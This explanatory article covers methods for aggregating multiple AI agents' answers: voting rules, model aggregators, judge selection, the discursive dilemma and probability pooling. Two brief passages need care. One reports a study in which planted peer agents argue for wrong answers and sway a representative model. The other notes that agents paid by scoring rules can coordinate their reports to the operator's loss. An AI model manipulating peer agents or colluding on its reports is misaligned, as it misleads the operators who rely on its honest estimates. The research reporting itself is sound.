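*Habermolt* (2026) applies this to agents that represent people in a deliberation. The agents write statements and rank one another's. The Schulze rule then combines the rankings, and it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The paper compares this with a design in which one model reads every opinion and writes a single consensus statement. In another variant, one model writes 15 deliberately varied statements and the agents only rank them. An operator can therefore use a model that writes well to produce the options without letting it choose the winner.

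### One model as the aggregator

Many systems instead give all the answers to one model, which selects or merges them. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) replaced majority voting with such a model for biomedical questions, because the model can penalise claims that the retrieved documents don't support and can combine useful details from different answers.

But a model told to "combine these" answers must apply some aggregation rule, even though nobody has chosen one. With the three reviews of the login change, it could follow the instruction by taking a majority vote or by letting any single objection block the change, and these two rules lead to opposite decisions.

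Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested which rule models' choices match when the request leaves it open. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had to recommend one of five options to two users who had rated them all. If r₁(a) and r₂(a) are the users' ratings of option a, then:

- The additive rule picks the option with the largest r₁(a) + r₂(a).
- The least-misery rule picks the option with the largest min{r₁(a), r₂(a)}, the rating from the less satisfied user.

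In one of Du's cases, the rules disagree:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, and least misery picks D. When the users let the model choose the method, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

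Du ran 600 such conflicts with random ratings and 600 with real film ratings. The table shows how often the models' recommendations matched the additive rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least misery rule.

| | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, nothing said about the method | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, method left to the model | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
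| Film ratings, nothing said about the method | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, method left to the model | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

All the models could apply either rule, and they found the correct winner in all 1,500 trials where Du named one. Without a named rule, the result depended on the model, the wording, the kind of ratings and chance. Repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen.

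These percentages describe the models' choices, which may match a rule that the models never applied. The test also covered only two users with numerical ratings. Written reviews probably leave more room for interpretation, since the model must also decide how serious each objection is.

An operator who knows which rule it wants can state it in the prompt. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model to follow the majority by default, exclude results with clear errors, and break ties in favour of the best-formatted and most detailed answer. An operator who hasn't chosen a rule can tell the model not to choose one. When Du's users kept the choice of method for themselves, the models explained which option each method would favour in the conflict cases and asked the users to choose. They almost never recommended an option.

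### How other agents' answers sway the aggregator

A model that reads arguments can also be swayed by bad ones. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a representative agent answered multiple-choice questions after reading five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. Between zero and five of the peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option.

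The table shows the results when GPT-4o played every role. The gender questions come from a test of social bias. The clear version includes the information needed to answer, but the ambiguous version doesn't, so its correct answer is "unknown".

| Misleading peers | Gender, ambiguous | Gender, clear | Science, maths and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 95.9% | 93.3% | 46.8% |
| 0 of 5 | 97.4% | 93.5% | 53.8% |
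| 2 of 5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 82.7% | 65.9% | 41.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 38.3% | 49.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 16.7% | 38.8% | 19.5% |

Ko and colleagues compare the decline to human conformity. But the representative still answered most of the gender questions correctly once three of the five peers supported the same wrong option, when a majority vote among them would always be wrong. With four or five misleading peers, though, it did far worse than it would have done alone.

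The prompts may explain part of this, because they told the representative to base its answer on the peers' responses and not to explain its reasoning. A reasoning model, o4-mini, was also vulnerable. Its accuracy on the ambiguous gender questions fell from 97.5% with no misleading peers to 21.5% with five. On clear questions about race, however, it was right 71.7% of the time with five misleading peers.

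Longer arguments were more persuasive. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B representative fell by about 10 percentage points on the clear bias questions, while a smaller Qwen2.5-7B representative lost three to four points. Stronger peers were also more persuasive. Three misleading peers reduced the 7B model's accuracy on the bias questions to 75.0% when they ran the same model and to 69.7% when they ran the 14B model. Claims of expertise and appeals to logic made the 14B representative less accurate on general-knowledge questions but had little effect on the 7B one.

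Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less swayed by length and style. Still, a vote on final answers ignores both, which is an advantage when some agents may be faulty or hostile. The influence of length is also a reason to be wary of breaking ties in favour of the most detailed answer.

### Selecting, merging and voting compared

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared three ways of combining drafts on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics, fiction and summaries. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a draft. Then a panel of three other models selected one, the three writers voted on the drafts, or Claude Sonnet merged them. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, adjusted for ties and differences between judges.

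| Method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel selects | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The writers vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| One model merges | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The original figures overstate the advantage of selection, because the panel that chose the drafts also graded the results. The independent judges ranked the methods in the same order, but with smaller gaps. There were only two independent judges, because Maryanskyy and colleagues dropped a third that had rated almost every comparison a tie.

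They explain the results with a measure of selector quality:

s = (quality of the chosen draft − average quality)/(quality of the best draft − average quality).

A random choice has an expected s of 0, and a perfect selector has an s of 1. Suppose drafts from three different models have an average quality of 60 and the best of each set averages 80, while the strongest model alone averages 70. A selector then needs an s above (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5 for the mixed group to be worth using. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that merging loses the advantage of having one outstanding draft. The choice of merger may also have mattered, since Claude Sonnet had to rewrite the work of Claude Opus, a more capable model.

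Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found the opposite for research reports. They ran an agent eight times on each task and gave the runs to AggAgent, a merging agent that can search the full record of each one. On the ResearchRubrics benchmark, AggAgent scored about 5 to 9 points higher than a single run, depending on the model. Merging only the final reports was less reliable, with effects from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.0. AggAgent did much worse on research reports when it had to select one run instead of merging them, but the difference was smaller on search questions with short answers.

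Different grading methods may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. ResearchRubrics awards points for each requirement that a report meets, so a merged report gains from every useful item it collects. Maryanskyy and colleagues' judges compared whole texts, so a merged answer could lose for being incoherent. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) fits this explanation. It also graded with detailed rubrics, and across 100 research tasks its merged answers scored 6.18 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8.34 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

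Code and plans are riskier to merge than reports because their parts depend on one another. One plan for the password fix might update the database first, and another the login service. Either could work, but a plan that mixes their steps might lock everyone out. Selecting one complete plan avoids this risk.

When questions have a single correct answer, merging has a smaller advantage over voting. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the merged answer differed from the majority's on 5% to 7% of questions. On about 1% of questions, it was correct even though every original answer was wrong, which is impossible when selecting one of the original answers. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that merging beat majority voting on eight of nine datasets. The exception was a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

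### How well models select

Selection works only if the judge can recognise the best answer, and a judge that seems accurate may not be able to. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over a single flawed one. Some decline is inevitable, because a judge that is right in 90% of pairwise comparisons would prefer the correct answer to all five rivals only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if its errors were independent.

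*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes how a judge can seem accurate overall by giving high marks to answers on easy questions and low marks to answers on hard ones, even if it can't distinguish between answers to the same question. In the paper's example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the same top score, so the system has to pick at random and gets an expected quality of about 0.74.

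*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) compared ways of choosing among four candidate answers, using only 30 questions. A judge with full control over the choice was right on 3 questions, a majority vote on 6, and taking the first answer on 4. The same judge was right on 8 when it could override the default choice only with certified evidence. An operator can limit a judge's authority in this way instead of choosing between a judge and a vote.

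### When a check makes voting unnecessary

If a test can reliably identify a correct answer, only one agent needs to find it, however many others disagree. If n agents are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight agents that are each right 20% of the time, that chance is 83%, even though a majority of them will rarely be right.

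In Lee and colleagues' tests, majority voting missed many of the correct answers that agents had found. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require searching the web, a single run of GLM-4.7-Flash was right 27% of the time. At least one of eight runs was right 59% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 32.7% of the time. Weighting the votes by the agents' stated confidence raised this to 50.7%, and AggAgent reached 56.0%. Althoubi, by contrast, found that weights computed from model output did not help. Stated confidence may have helped on BrowseComp because an agent that has searched the web has a better idea of whether it found the answer.

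Few tests are perfect. Suppose 20% of programs are correct, and a test passes all of these along with 10% of the faulty ones. Of the programs that pass, 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08) = 71% are correct, up from 20% before the test. The operator can still group the remaining programs by behaviour and take one from the largest group. Tests that a model writes for its own code are less reliable, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests.

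Software can usually check only part of a plan. It can check whether the plan stays within budget and puts its steps in a possible order, which rules out some candidates before anyone votes. Deciding whether the remaining plans are worth carrying out requires a judge or a vote.

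## Majority votes on logically linked questions

When no test can settle whether a code change or a plan is good, an operator can split the question into parts and have the agents vote on each part. The majority's answers may then contradict one another, even if every agent's own answers are consistent.

Suppose a company should merge a change only if it is correct (the code does what it is meant to do) and authorised (someone with the right to request the change has done so). Three agents review a change:

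| | Correct? | Authorised? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three agents apply the company's rule properly. Yet a majority considers the change correct, a majority considers it authorised, and a majority rejects it. This happens because only agent 1 considers the change both correct and authorised.

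This is the *discursive dilemma*. In 1986, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described a version in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The philosopher Philip Pettit later gave it the broader name because the problem doesn't depend on any legal doctrine.

### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, applies when agents judge two independent statements and a third that joins them with "and", "or" or "if … then". No aggregation rule then meets all four of these conditions:

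- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile in which each agent's answers are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the collective answers are also complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the agents swap reports.
- Systematicity: the collective answer to each question depends only on the agents' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

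The three reviewers are enough to show the conflict. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many agents accept it, and the rule must treat "merge" and "don't merge" alike. If the rule accepts any statement with two supporters, it must reject any statement with one, because the opposite statement has two. Its verdict is then that the change is correct and authorised but should not be merged. If the rule instead rejects statements with two supporters and accepts those with one, its verdict is that the change is neither correct nor authorised but should be merged. Both results are inconsistent, and under universal domain the rule cannot exclude this profile.

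A majority cycle has the same structure, with votes on statements such as "A is better than B". A later theorem of this kind implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

### What each escape gives up

| Procedure | Result for the three reviewers | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Correct, authorised, merge | Systematicity |
| Vote on the conclusion | Don't merge, with no collective answer on the two conditions | Collective rationality |
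| Settle the questions in a fixed order | Depends on the order | Systematicity |
| Choose the nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | Systematicity |

In the *premise-based procedure*, the agents vote on whether the change is correct and whether it is authorised, and the operator applies the company's rule to the results. The decision to merge then ignores the agents' own verdicts on merging, so systematicity fails. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) considers the procedure practical because an operator can set it up to always give complete and consistent results.

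The *conclusion-based procedure* counts only the votes on merging. It can't produce a contradiction, but it leaves the other questions unanswered. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says this may be good enough for courts but is unacceptable in general. In code review, someone whose change was rejected wouldn't know whether to fix the code or ask for permission.

A *sequential procedure* takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each, unless earlier answers already determine the result. If the question of merging comes last, the company merges the change. If it comes first, the company rejects the change, and the reason depends on which question comes second. If correctness is second, the majority answers yes, which implies that the change is unauthorised, although two of the three agents consider it authorised. If authorisation is second, the procedure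 concludes that the change is incorrect. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose both the decision and the reason for it.

A *distance-based procedure* chooses the consistent set of answers that has the fewest total disagreements with the agents' answers. Answering yes to everything, which merges the change, disagrees with agents 2 and 3 on two answers each, a total of four. Adopting agent 2's or agent 3's answers also gives four, and answering no to everything gives five. The first three sets tie, so the operator needs a tie-break. Larger groups can produce a clear winner. If three of seven agents answer yes to everything, two doubt only the authorisation and two doubt only the correctness, merging has the smallest total, eight. The procedure violates systematicity because the answer to one question can depend on the votes on another. When applied to rankings, it is the Kemeny rule.

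Giving agents unequal weights doesn't avoid the theorem, because the impossibility remains if anonymity is replaced by the weaker requirement that no agent be a dictator. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for every answer guarantees consistency here, but not completeness. With three agents, this threshold requires unanimity, which would leave all three questions in the example undecided. That may be acceptable if a person can take over.

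### Premise voting and conclusion voting compared

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the first two procedures by how often they reach the right decision. If each agent is right 70% of the time on each condition, and all these judgements are independent, a majority of three is right about any one condition 78.4% of the time.

When the change is both correct and authorised, premise voting approves it only if the majority is right about both conditions, which happens 0.784² = 61.5% of the time. Under conclusion voting, an agent approves the change only if it judges both conditions correctly, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. A majority of three such agents approves it 48.5% of the time.

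If exactly one condition fails, premise voting wrongly merges the change when the majority is right about the condition that holds and wrong about the one that fails. The chance of that is 0.784 × 0.216 = 16.9%, so premise voting is right 83.1% of the time. A single agent wrongly approves such a change 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, so conclusion voting is right 88.6% of the time.

| Share of correct decisions | Premises, 3 agents | Conclusion, 3 agents | Premises, 9 agents | Conclusion, 9 agents |
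|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61.5% | 48.5% | 81.2% | 47.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 83.1% | 88.6% | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| Both fail | 95.3% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Premise voting is better at accepting good changes, and conclusion voting is better at stopping bad ones. List (2002) points out in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that the procedures give different decisions only when the discursive dilemma occurs, so choosing between them means deciding what to do in that case.

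In a dilemma with three agents, each condition passes by two votes to one. One yes cancels the no, so the evidence for each condition is equivalent to a single yes from an agent that is right 70% of the time. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding before the review, it now has a 70% chance, and the chance that both hold is only 49%, so merging would be a mistake slightly more often than not. Across all changes reviewed by three agents, the procedures are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for premise voting and 80.9% for conclusion voting.

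If each condition holds for 90% of proposed changes, the same votes make it about 91% likely that both hold. Merging is then better unless a bad merge does more than about ten times the harm of a wrongly rejected change. A company might accept that risk for the colour of a button but not for its login code, so it could use premise voting for the button and conclusion voting for the login code.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, prove that premise voting is the better of the two procedures if false acceptances and false rejections have equal weight. This holds for groups of any size, as long as each member is more likely to be right than a coin flip. The near tie above doesn't contradict this result, because equal weights suit a case where good and bad changes are equally common, and only a quarter of changes are good if each condition holds half the time. With unequal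 weights, they find that either procedure can be better.

As a compromise, they also propose merging if the agents that answer yes to both conditions outnumber those that deny the first and also outnumber those that deny the second. The seven agents above would merge under this rule, by three to two in each comparison, although only three of them favour merging. For groups of three or five, the rule gives the same result as conclusion voting.

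Adding agents can make conclusion voting worse. List shows that if both conditions hold and each agent's reliability on each condition is between 50% and about 70.7% (the square root of one half), each agent is more likely than not to reject the change, so conclusion voting becomes almost certain to reject it as the group grows. At 60% reliability, conclusion voting accepts a good change 29.5% of the time with three agents and 18.9% with nine, while premise voting improves from 42.0% to 53.8%.

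A correct decision can also rest on a mistake. If an authorised change contains a bug, an agent that overlooks the bug and wrongly doubts the authorisation still votes to reject. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also count how often each procedure is right for the right reasons. With three agents that are each 70% accurate on each condition, premise voting gets both conditions right 61.5% of the time, regardless of which conditions hold, while a majority of the agents gets both right only 48.5% of the time. Premise voting never does worse by this standard. The standard matters when someone will act on the reasons, as whoever wrote a rejected change usually must.

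A reader commenting on *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a blog post about Pettit's work, objects that premise voting rounds each vote to true or false and then reasons from the rounded values as if they were facts. The calculation above supports this objection for small groups, because premise voting turns two conditions that are each 70% likely into a firm yes. The objection is weaker when the majorities are large. For example, nine agents can produce a dilemma with votes of seven to two and six to three, and the probability that both conditions hold is then about 91%, even without favourable prior odds.

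All these figures assume independence, which groups of language models often lack. If the agents are near copies, they will rarely split in the way that creates a dilemma, and the choice of procedure will matter less. List makes a similar point about a single agent's judgements. An agent that misreads a change may get both conditions wrong, and if each agent's two judgements were always right or wrong together, the procedures would never disagree.

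### Checklists, plans, reports and edits

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes combining several AI agents' inputs as one case of this general problem. Checklists are a simple example. Suppose a release must pass three checks, and each of three agents thinks a different one fails. A majority vote on each check passes all three, each by two votes to one, even though every agent would block the release.

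Long checklists widen the gap between the procedures. Suppose a release meets all ten items on a list, and three independent agents are each right 90% of the time on each item. Each agent ticks all ten boxes 35% of the time, so conclusion voting approves the release 28% of the time, compared with 75% for premise voting. If the release instead fails one item, premise voting wrongly approves it 2.2% of the time and conclusion voting 0.4%. An operator that asks agents for one overall verdict on a long list should expect many false rejections.

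Majority voting can produce the same inconsistency in a multi-step plan, even without an outside rule. Three agents might vote on whether to move a database, whether the move would require downtime, and whether to schedule downtime. If one agent answers yes to all three questions, another answers yes only to the first, and the third answers yes only to the second, the majority decides to move the database, agrees that this requires downtime, and schedules none.

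In structured reports, the linked answers may be numbers. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the product of the first two is €2,756 billion. Averages have the same problem. One remedy is to take the medians of the first two figures and multiply them to get the third, which is premise voting with numbers. Dietrich and List warn that the result depends on which figures are treated as premises, and that in a system such as the climate there may be no clear way to choose them.

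Sets of edits can clash too. Suppose any two of edits A, B and C fit within a program's memory limit, but all three exceed it. If one agent proposes A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C, each edit gets two votes, so a majority vote on each edit applies all three. Edits that clash only in pairs don't cause this problem, because any two majorities share at least one agent, and that agent would have had to propose both clashing edits. In general, separate majority votes can contradict one another only if some set of three or more answers is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. An operator can look for such sets before deciding how to hold the vote.

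### How often the dilemma occurs

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how often groups of language models produce the discursive dilemma. The available figures come from theory. List calculates that, with two conditions and a conclusion, three independent agents produce a dilemma 9.4% of the time and eleven agents 21.6% of the time if all four consistent sets of answers are equally likely. The figures rise to 21.6% and 61.9% if agents almost never deny both conditions and the other three sets are equally likely.

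List concludes that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions. Liu and Xia (2021), however, in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, consider it unclear whether the dilemma matters in practice, partly because there is little data from courts and similar bodies. Their theorem allows any correlation between agents' underlying views and assumes independent noise in each. As the group grows, the chance of a dilemma either approaches zero or stays substantial, depending on the underlying views.

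Discussion before the vote might reduce the problem by bringing the agents' views on each condition closer together. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that deliberation among small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made their collective judgements more accurate than aggregation alone did. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that majorities on linked questions will be consistent with one another.

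Language models may also contradict themselves, for instance by answering yes to both conditions and no to merging. List's calculations exclude such answers. An operator can prevent them by asking each agent only about the conditions and working out its verdict from its answers, though this would miss any objection that the conditions don't cover. The operator can then apply both procedures to the same answers and send any change on which the results differ to a person.

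## Combining probabilities

Yes/no votes don't record how unsure the agents are, but an opinion pool can reflect their uncertainty in the collective answer. However, the right pooled estimate depends on how much evidence the agents share, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone.

### Scoring a probability

If an agent gives a code change a 70% chance of breaking the login page and the page keeps working, the agent may still have judged the evidence well. An operator can assess such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares many of them with what happened. The most common is the *Brier score*,

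(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent expects its best score if it reports its true probability. An agent that believes 70% and reports p expects a score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

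Suppose an agent believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and its penalty is the squared difference between the probability it reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. An honest report minimizes its expected penalty. Some natural alternatives lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the same agent would expect 0.42 from an honest report and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

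The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, and it underlies a widely used automated market maker. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an agent says 99% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, keep pooled forecasts between 5% and 95% to limit the penalty for any single mistake.

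Both scores reward *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But if 30% of changes break something, an agent that gives every change a 30% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated and still can't help anyone choose which changes to merge.

### Four ways to pool

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to one. The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability. With more than two options, it raises each agent's probability for an option to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results for each option, and rescales the products to add up to one. The *median* is the middle estimate.

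*Extremizing* pushes the pooled estimate P away from one half by multiplying the average log-odds by a number d greater than one:

log(P/(1 − P)) = d × (average of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))).

Suppose three agents report 50%, 60% and 99%. The median is 60%, the linear pool with equal weights gives 70%, and the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 84%. Extremizing the logarithmic pool with d = √3, the value that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) use in *AIA Forecaster*, gives 95%. The logarithmic pool gives near-certain agents a lot of influence. If one agent reports 0% and nobody reports 100%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever the others report.

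### What each pool preserves

Four properties seem desirable in a pool:

- Unanimity: if all agents report the same probabilities, the pool does too.
- Consistent sums: adding the probabilities of two causes before pooling gives the same result as adding them afterwards.
- Consistent updating: if all agents learn the same new fact, it makes no difference whether the operator pools their estimates before or after they take it into account.
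- Independence: if every agent considers two events independent, they are also independent in the pool.

| Pool | Unanimity | Consistent sums | Consistent updating | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Logarithmic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median | Yes | No | Only for one yes/no question and an odd number of agents | No |
| Extremized logarithmic | No | No | No | Yes |

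The probability that the logarithmic pool gives one outcome can depend on how the other outcomes are grouped. Suppose one agent blames a crash on the cache with probability 80%, the database with 10% and the network with 10%, and another assigns them 20%, 70% and 10%. Both agents give the network 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 13%. If the operator first merges the cache and the database into "not the network", the pool gives the network 10%.

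The linear pool can give different results depending on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two agents put the probability that the change is faulty at 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. A test then returns a result that is four times as likely if the change is faulty as if it is not. Updating the pooled 50% gives 80%. If the agents update first, they move to 94% and 50%, which average to 72%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order.

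*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) reports that, with three or more options, any pool with unanimity and consistent sums is linear, and any pool with unanimity and consistent updating is logarithmic. So in that case a pool can have all three properties only by giving one agent all the weight. Some statisticians don't regard this as a serious problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes their argument that a pooled estimate isn't any individual's belief, so it needn't behave like one.

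The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools can depend on the task. The logarithmic pool's main weakness is that grouping outcomes before pooling can give different probabilities from grouping them afterward. This doesn't matter for a single yes/no question, which has only two outcomes and needs no grouping. An operator who wants to group and regroup a long list of possible causes has more reason to use the linear pool, which gives the same probabilities either way.

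### Three agents that each say 70%

Suppose three agents estimate the chance that a change breaks the login page. Each starts at 50% and ends at 70% after finding a separate piece of evidence, one by reading the code, another by running the program and the third by studying the server logs. An agent that moves from 50% to 70% must have found evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the change breaks the page as if it doesn't. Because the three pieces of evidence are independent, these ratios multiply, which raises the odds from even to (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1. The combined estimate should therefore be about 93%.

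If all three agents base their estimates on the same bug report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the right combined estimate is 70%.

All three agents report 70% in both cases. A formula that uses only these three numbers must return the same result in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all return 70%, which is right only if the evidence is fully shared. Extremizing with d = 3 returns 93%, which is right only if the evidence is fully separate. Extremizing with d = √3 returns 81%, which happens to be about right for an operator who considers the two cases equally likely after seeing the three reports.

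Most real groups fall in between. If the agents' evidence is equally strong and has normally distributed noise with correlation r, the correct d is the effective number of votes for that correlation. But the operator has to get r from somewhere other than the three reports.

The combined estimate also depends on where the agents start. If they start at 90% instead of 50%, a report of 70% means that each has found evidence against a breakage. Three separate pieces of such evidence lower the combined estimate to about 14%. Extremizing away from one half would wrongly push it above 70%. When evidence is separate, the operator should add each agent's shift from the shared prior to that prior, measuring both in log-odds. According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Dietrich and List derive this kind of pool by requiring that one agent's private evidence shift the pool the same way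 it shifts the agent.

An operator can therefore learn more by asking each agent for its starting estimate and sources than by refining the formula. The operator can also control what the agents read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving each agent its own part of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving all agents the same material.

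### What averaging gains

Averaging forecasts helps even an operator who knows nothing about the agents' evidence. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the agents' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two agents assign an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event didn't happen.

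The average forecast therefore never scores worse than the agents do on average, though it may well score worse than the best of them. This is no reason to seek disagreement for its own sake. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns that the terms in the equation can't vary independently. Adding a wildly wrong agent increases the variance, but also the average error.

The choice of pool can depend on the scoring rule. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that matches every proper scoring rule with the pool that guarantees the largest gain in score over trusting an agent chosen at random. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score.

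Agents paid by their scores can exploit the same gain by coordinating their reports. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for an agent acting alone, but not necessarily for a group that can coordinate. If the two agents above both report 70%, their total penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if the event happens and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. The operator then loses their separate estimates. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a proof that for yes/no questions, no scoring rule that applies equally to all agents can prevent them from gaining this way.

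### Averages, supervisors and calibration

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 language models' forecasts on each of 31 yes/no questions. According to Douven, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could have detected only a large difference, and it didn't compare the median with other pooling methods.

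Alur and colleagues tested a more elaborate system in 2025, in which ten runs of an agent each search the news and make a forecast. A supervising agent then identifies where the runs disagree, searches for facts that could settle the disagreement and proposes a new forecast. The system uses the new forecast only if the supervisor is highly confident in the change. Otherwise, it keeps the average of the ten forecasts. The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting.

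| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Average, then pushed away from one half | 0.1076 |

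The choice among simple pools hardly matters here. Supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the average because, according to Alur and colleagues, they gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor that could search beat the average by only 0.0015. Measuring a single random run a second time gave 0.1199 instead of 0.1182, a larger difference of 0.0017, though a single run is also noisier than an average of ten.

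*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a case where a supervisor that checks facts could have helped. Five runs of one agent estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run discovered that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update, and it submitted 28%. The average of the five was 57%, and the site didn't make the change. Averaging gave the run with the most useful fact the same weight as the others, whereas a supervisor could have checked that fact and given the run more weight.

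The largest improvement in the table came from *Platt scaling*, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and can add another. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by √3 and added nothing, which has the same effect as extremizing. They report a score of 0.1076 for both the plain average with this correction and their complete system, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still helps once the forecasts are calibrated. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions, instead of fixing it in advance, gave a score of 0.1104, which was still better than no correction.

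Pushing estimates away from 50% might help for two reasons, both of which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes to earlier work by Baron and colleagues. Agents may hold partly separate evidence, as in the 93% case, or each agent's own forecasts may be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues attribute the benefit to the second reason and suggest that preference training makes language models hedge. In their example, a model reports 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%. This explanation is plausible for ten runs of the same system, which probably find much of the same news.

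Extremizing would do harm if the forecasts were overconfident. Murphy's system does the reverse, averaging the log-odds of five runs and pulling the result towards a prior when the runs disagree. It then applies Platt scaling with separate adjustments for different sources of questions. An operator should check past forecasts for overconfidence or underconfidence before choosing a correction.

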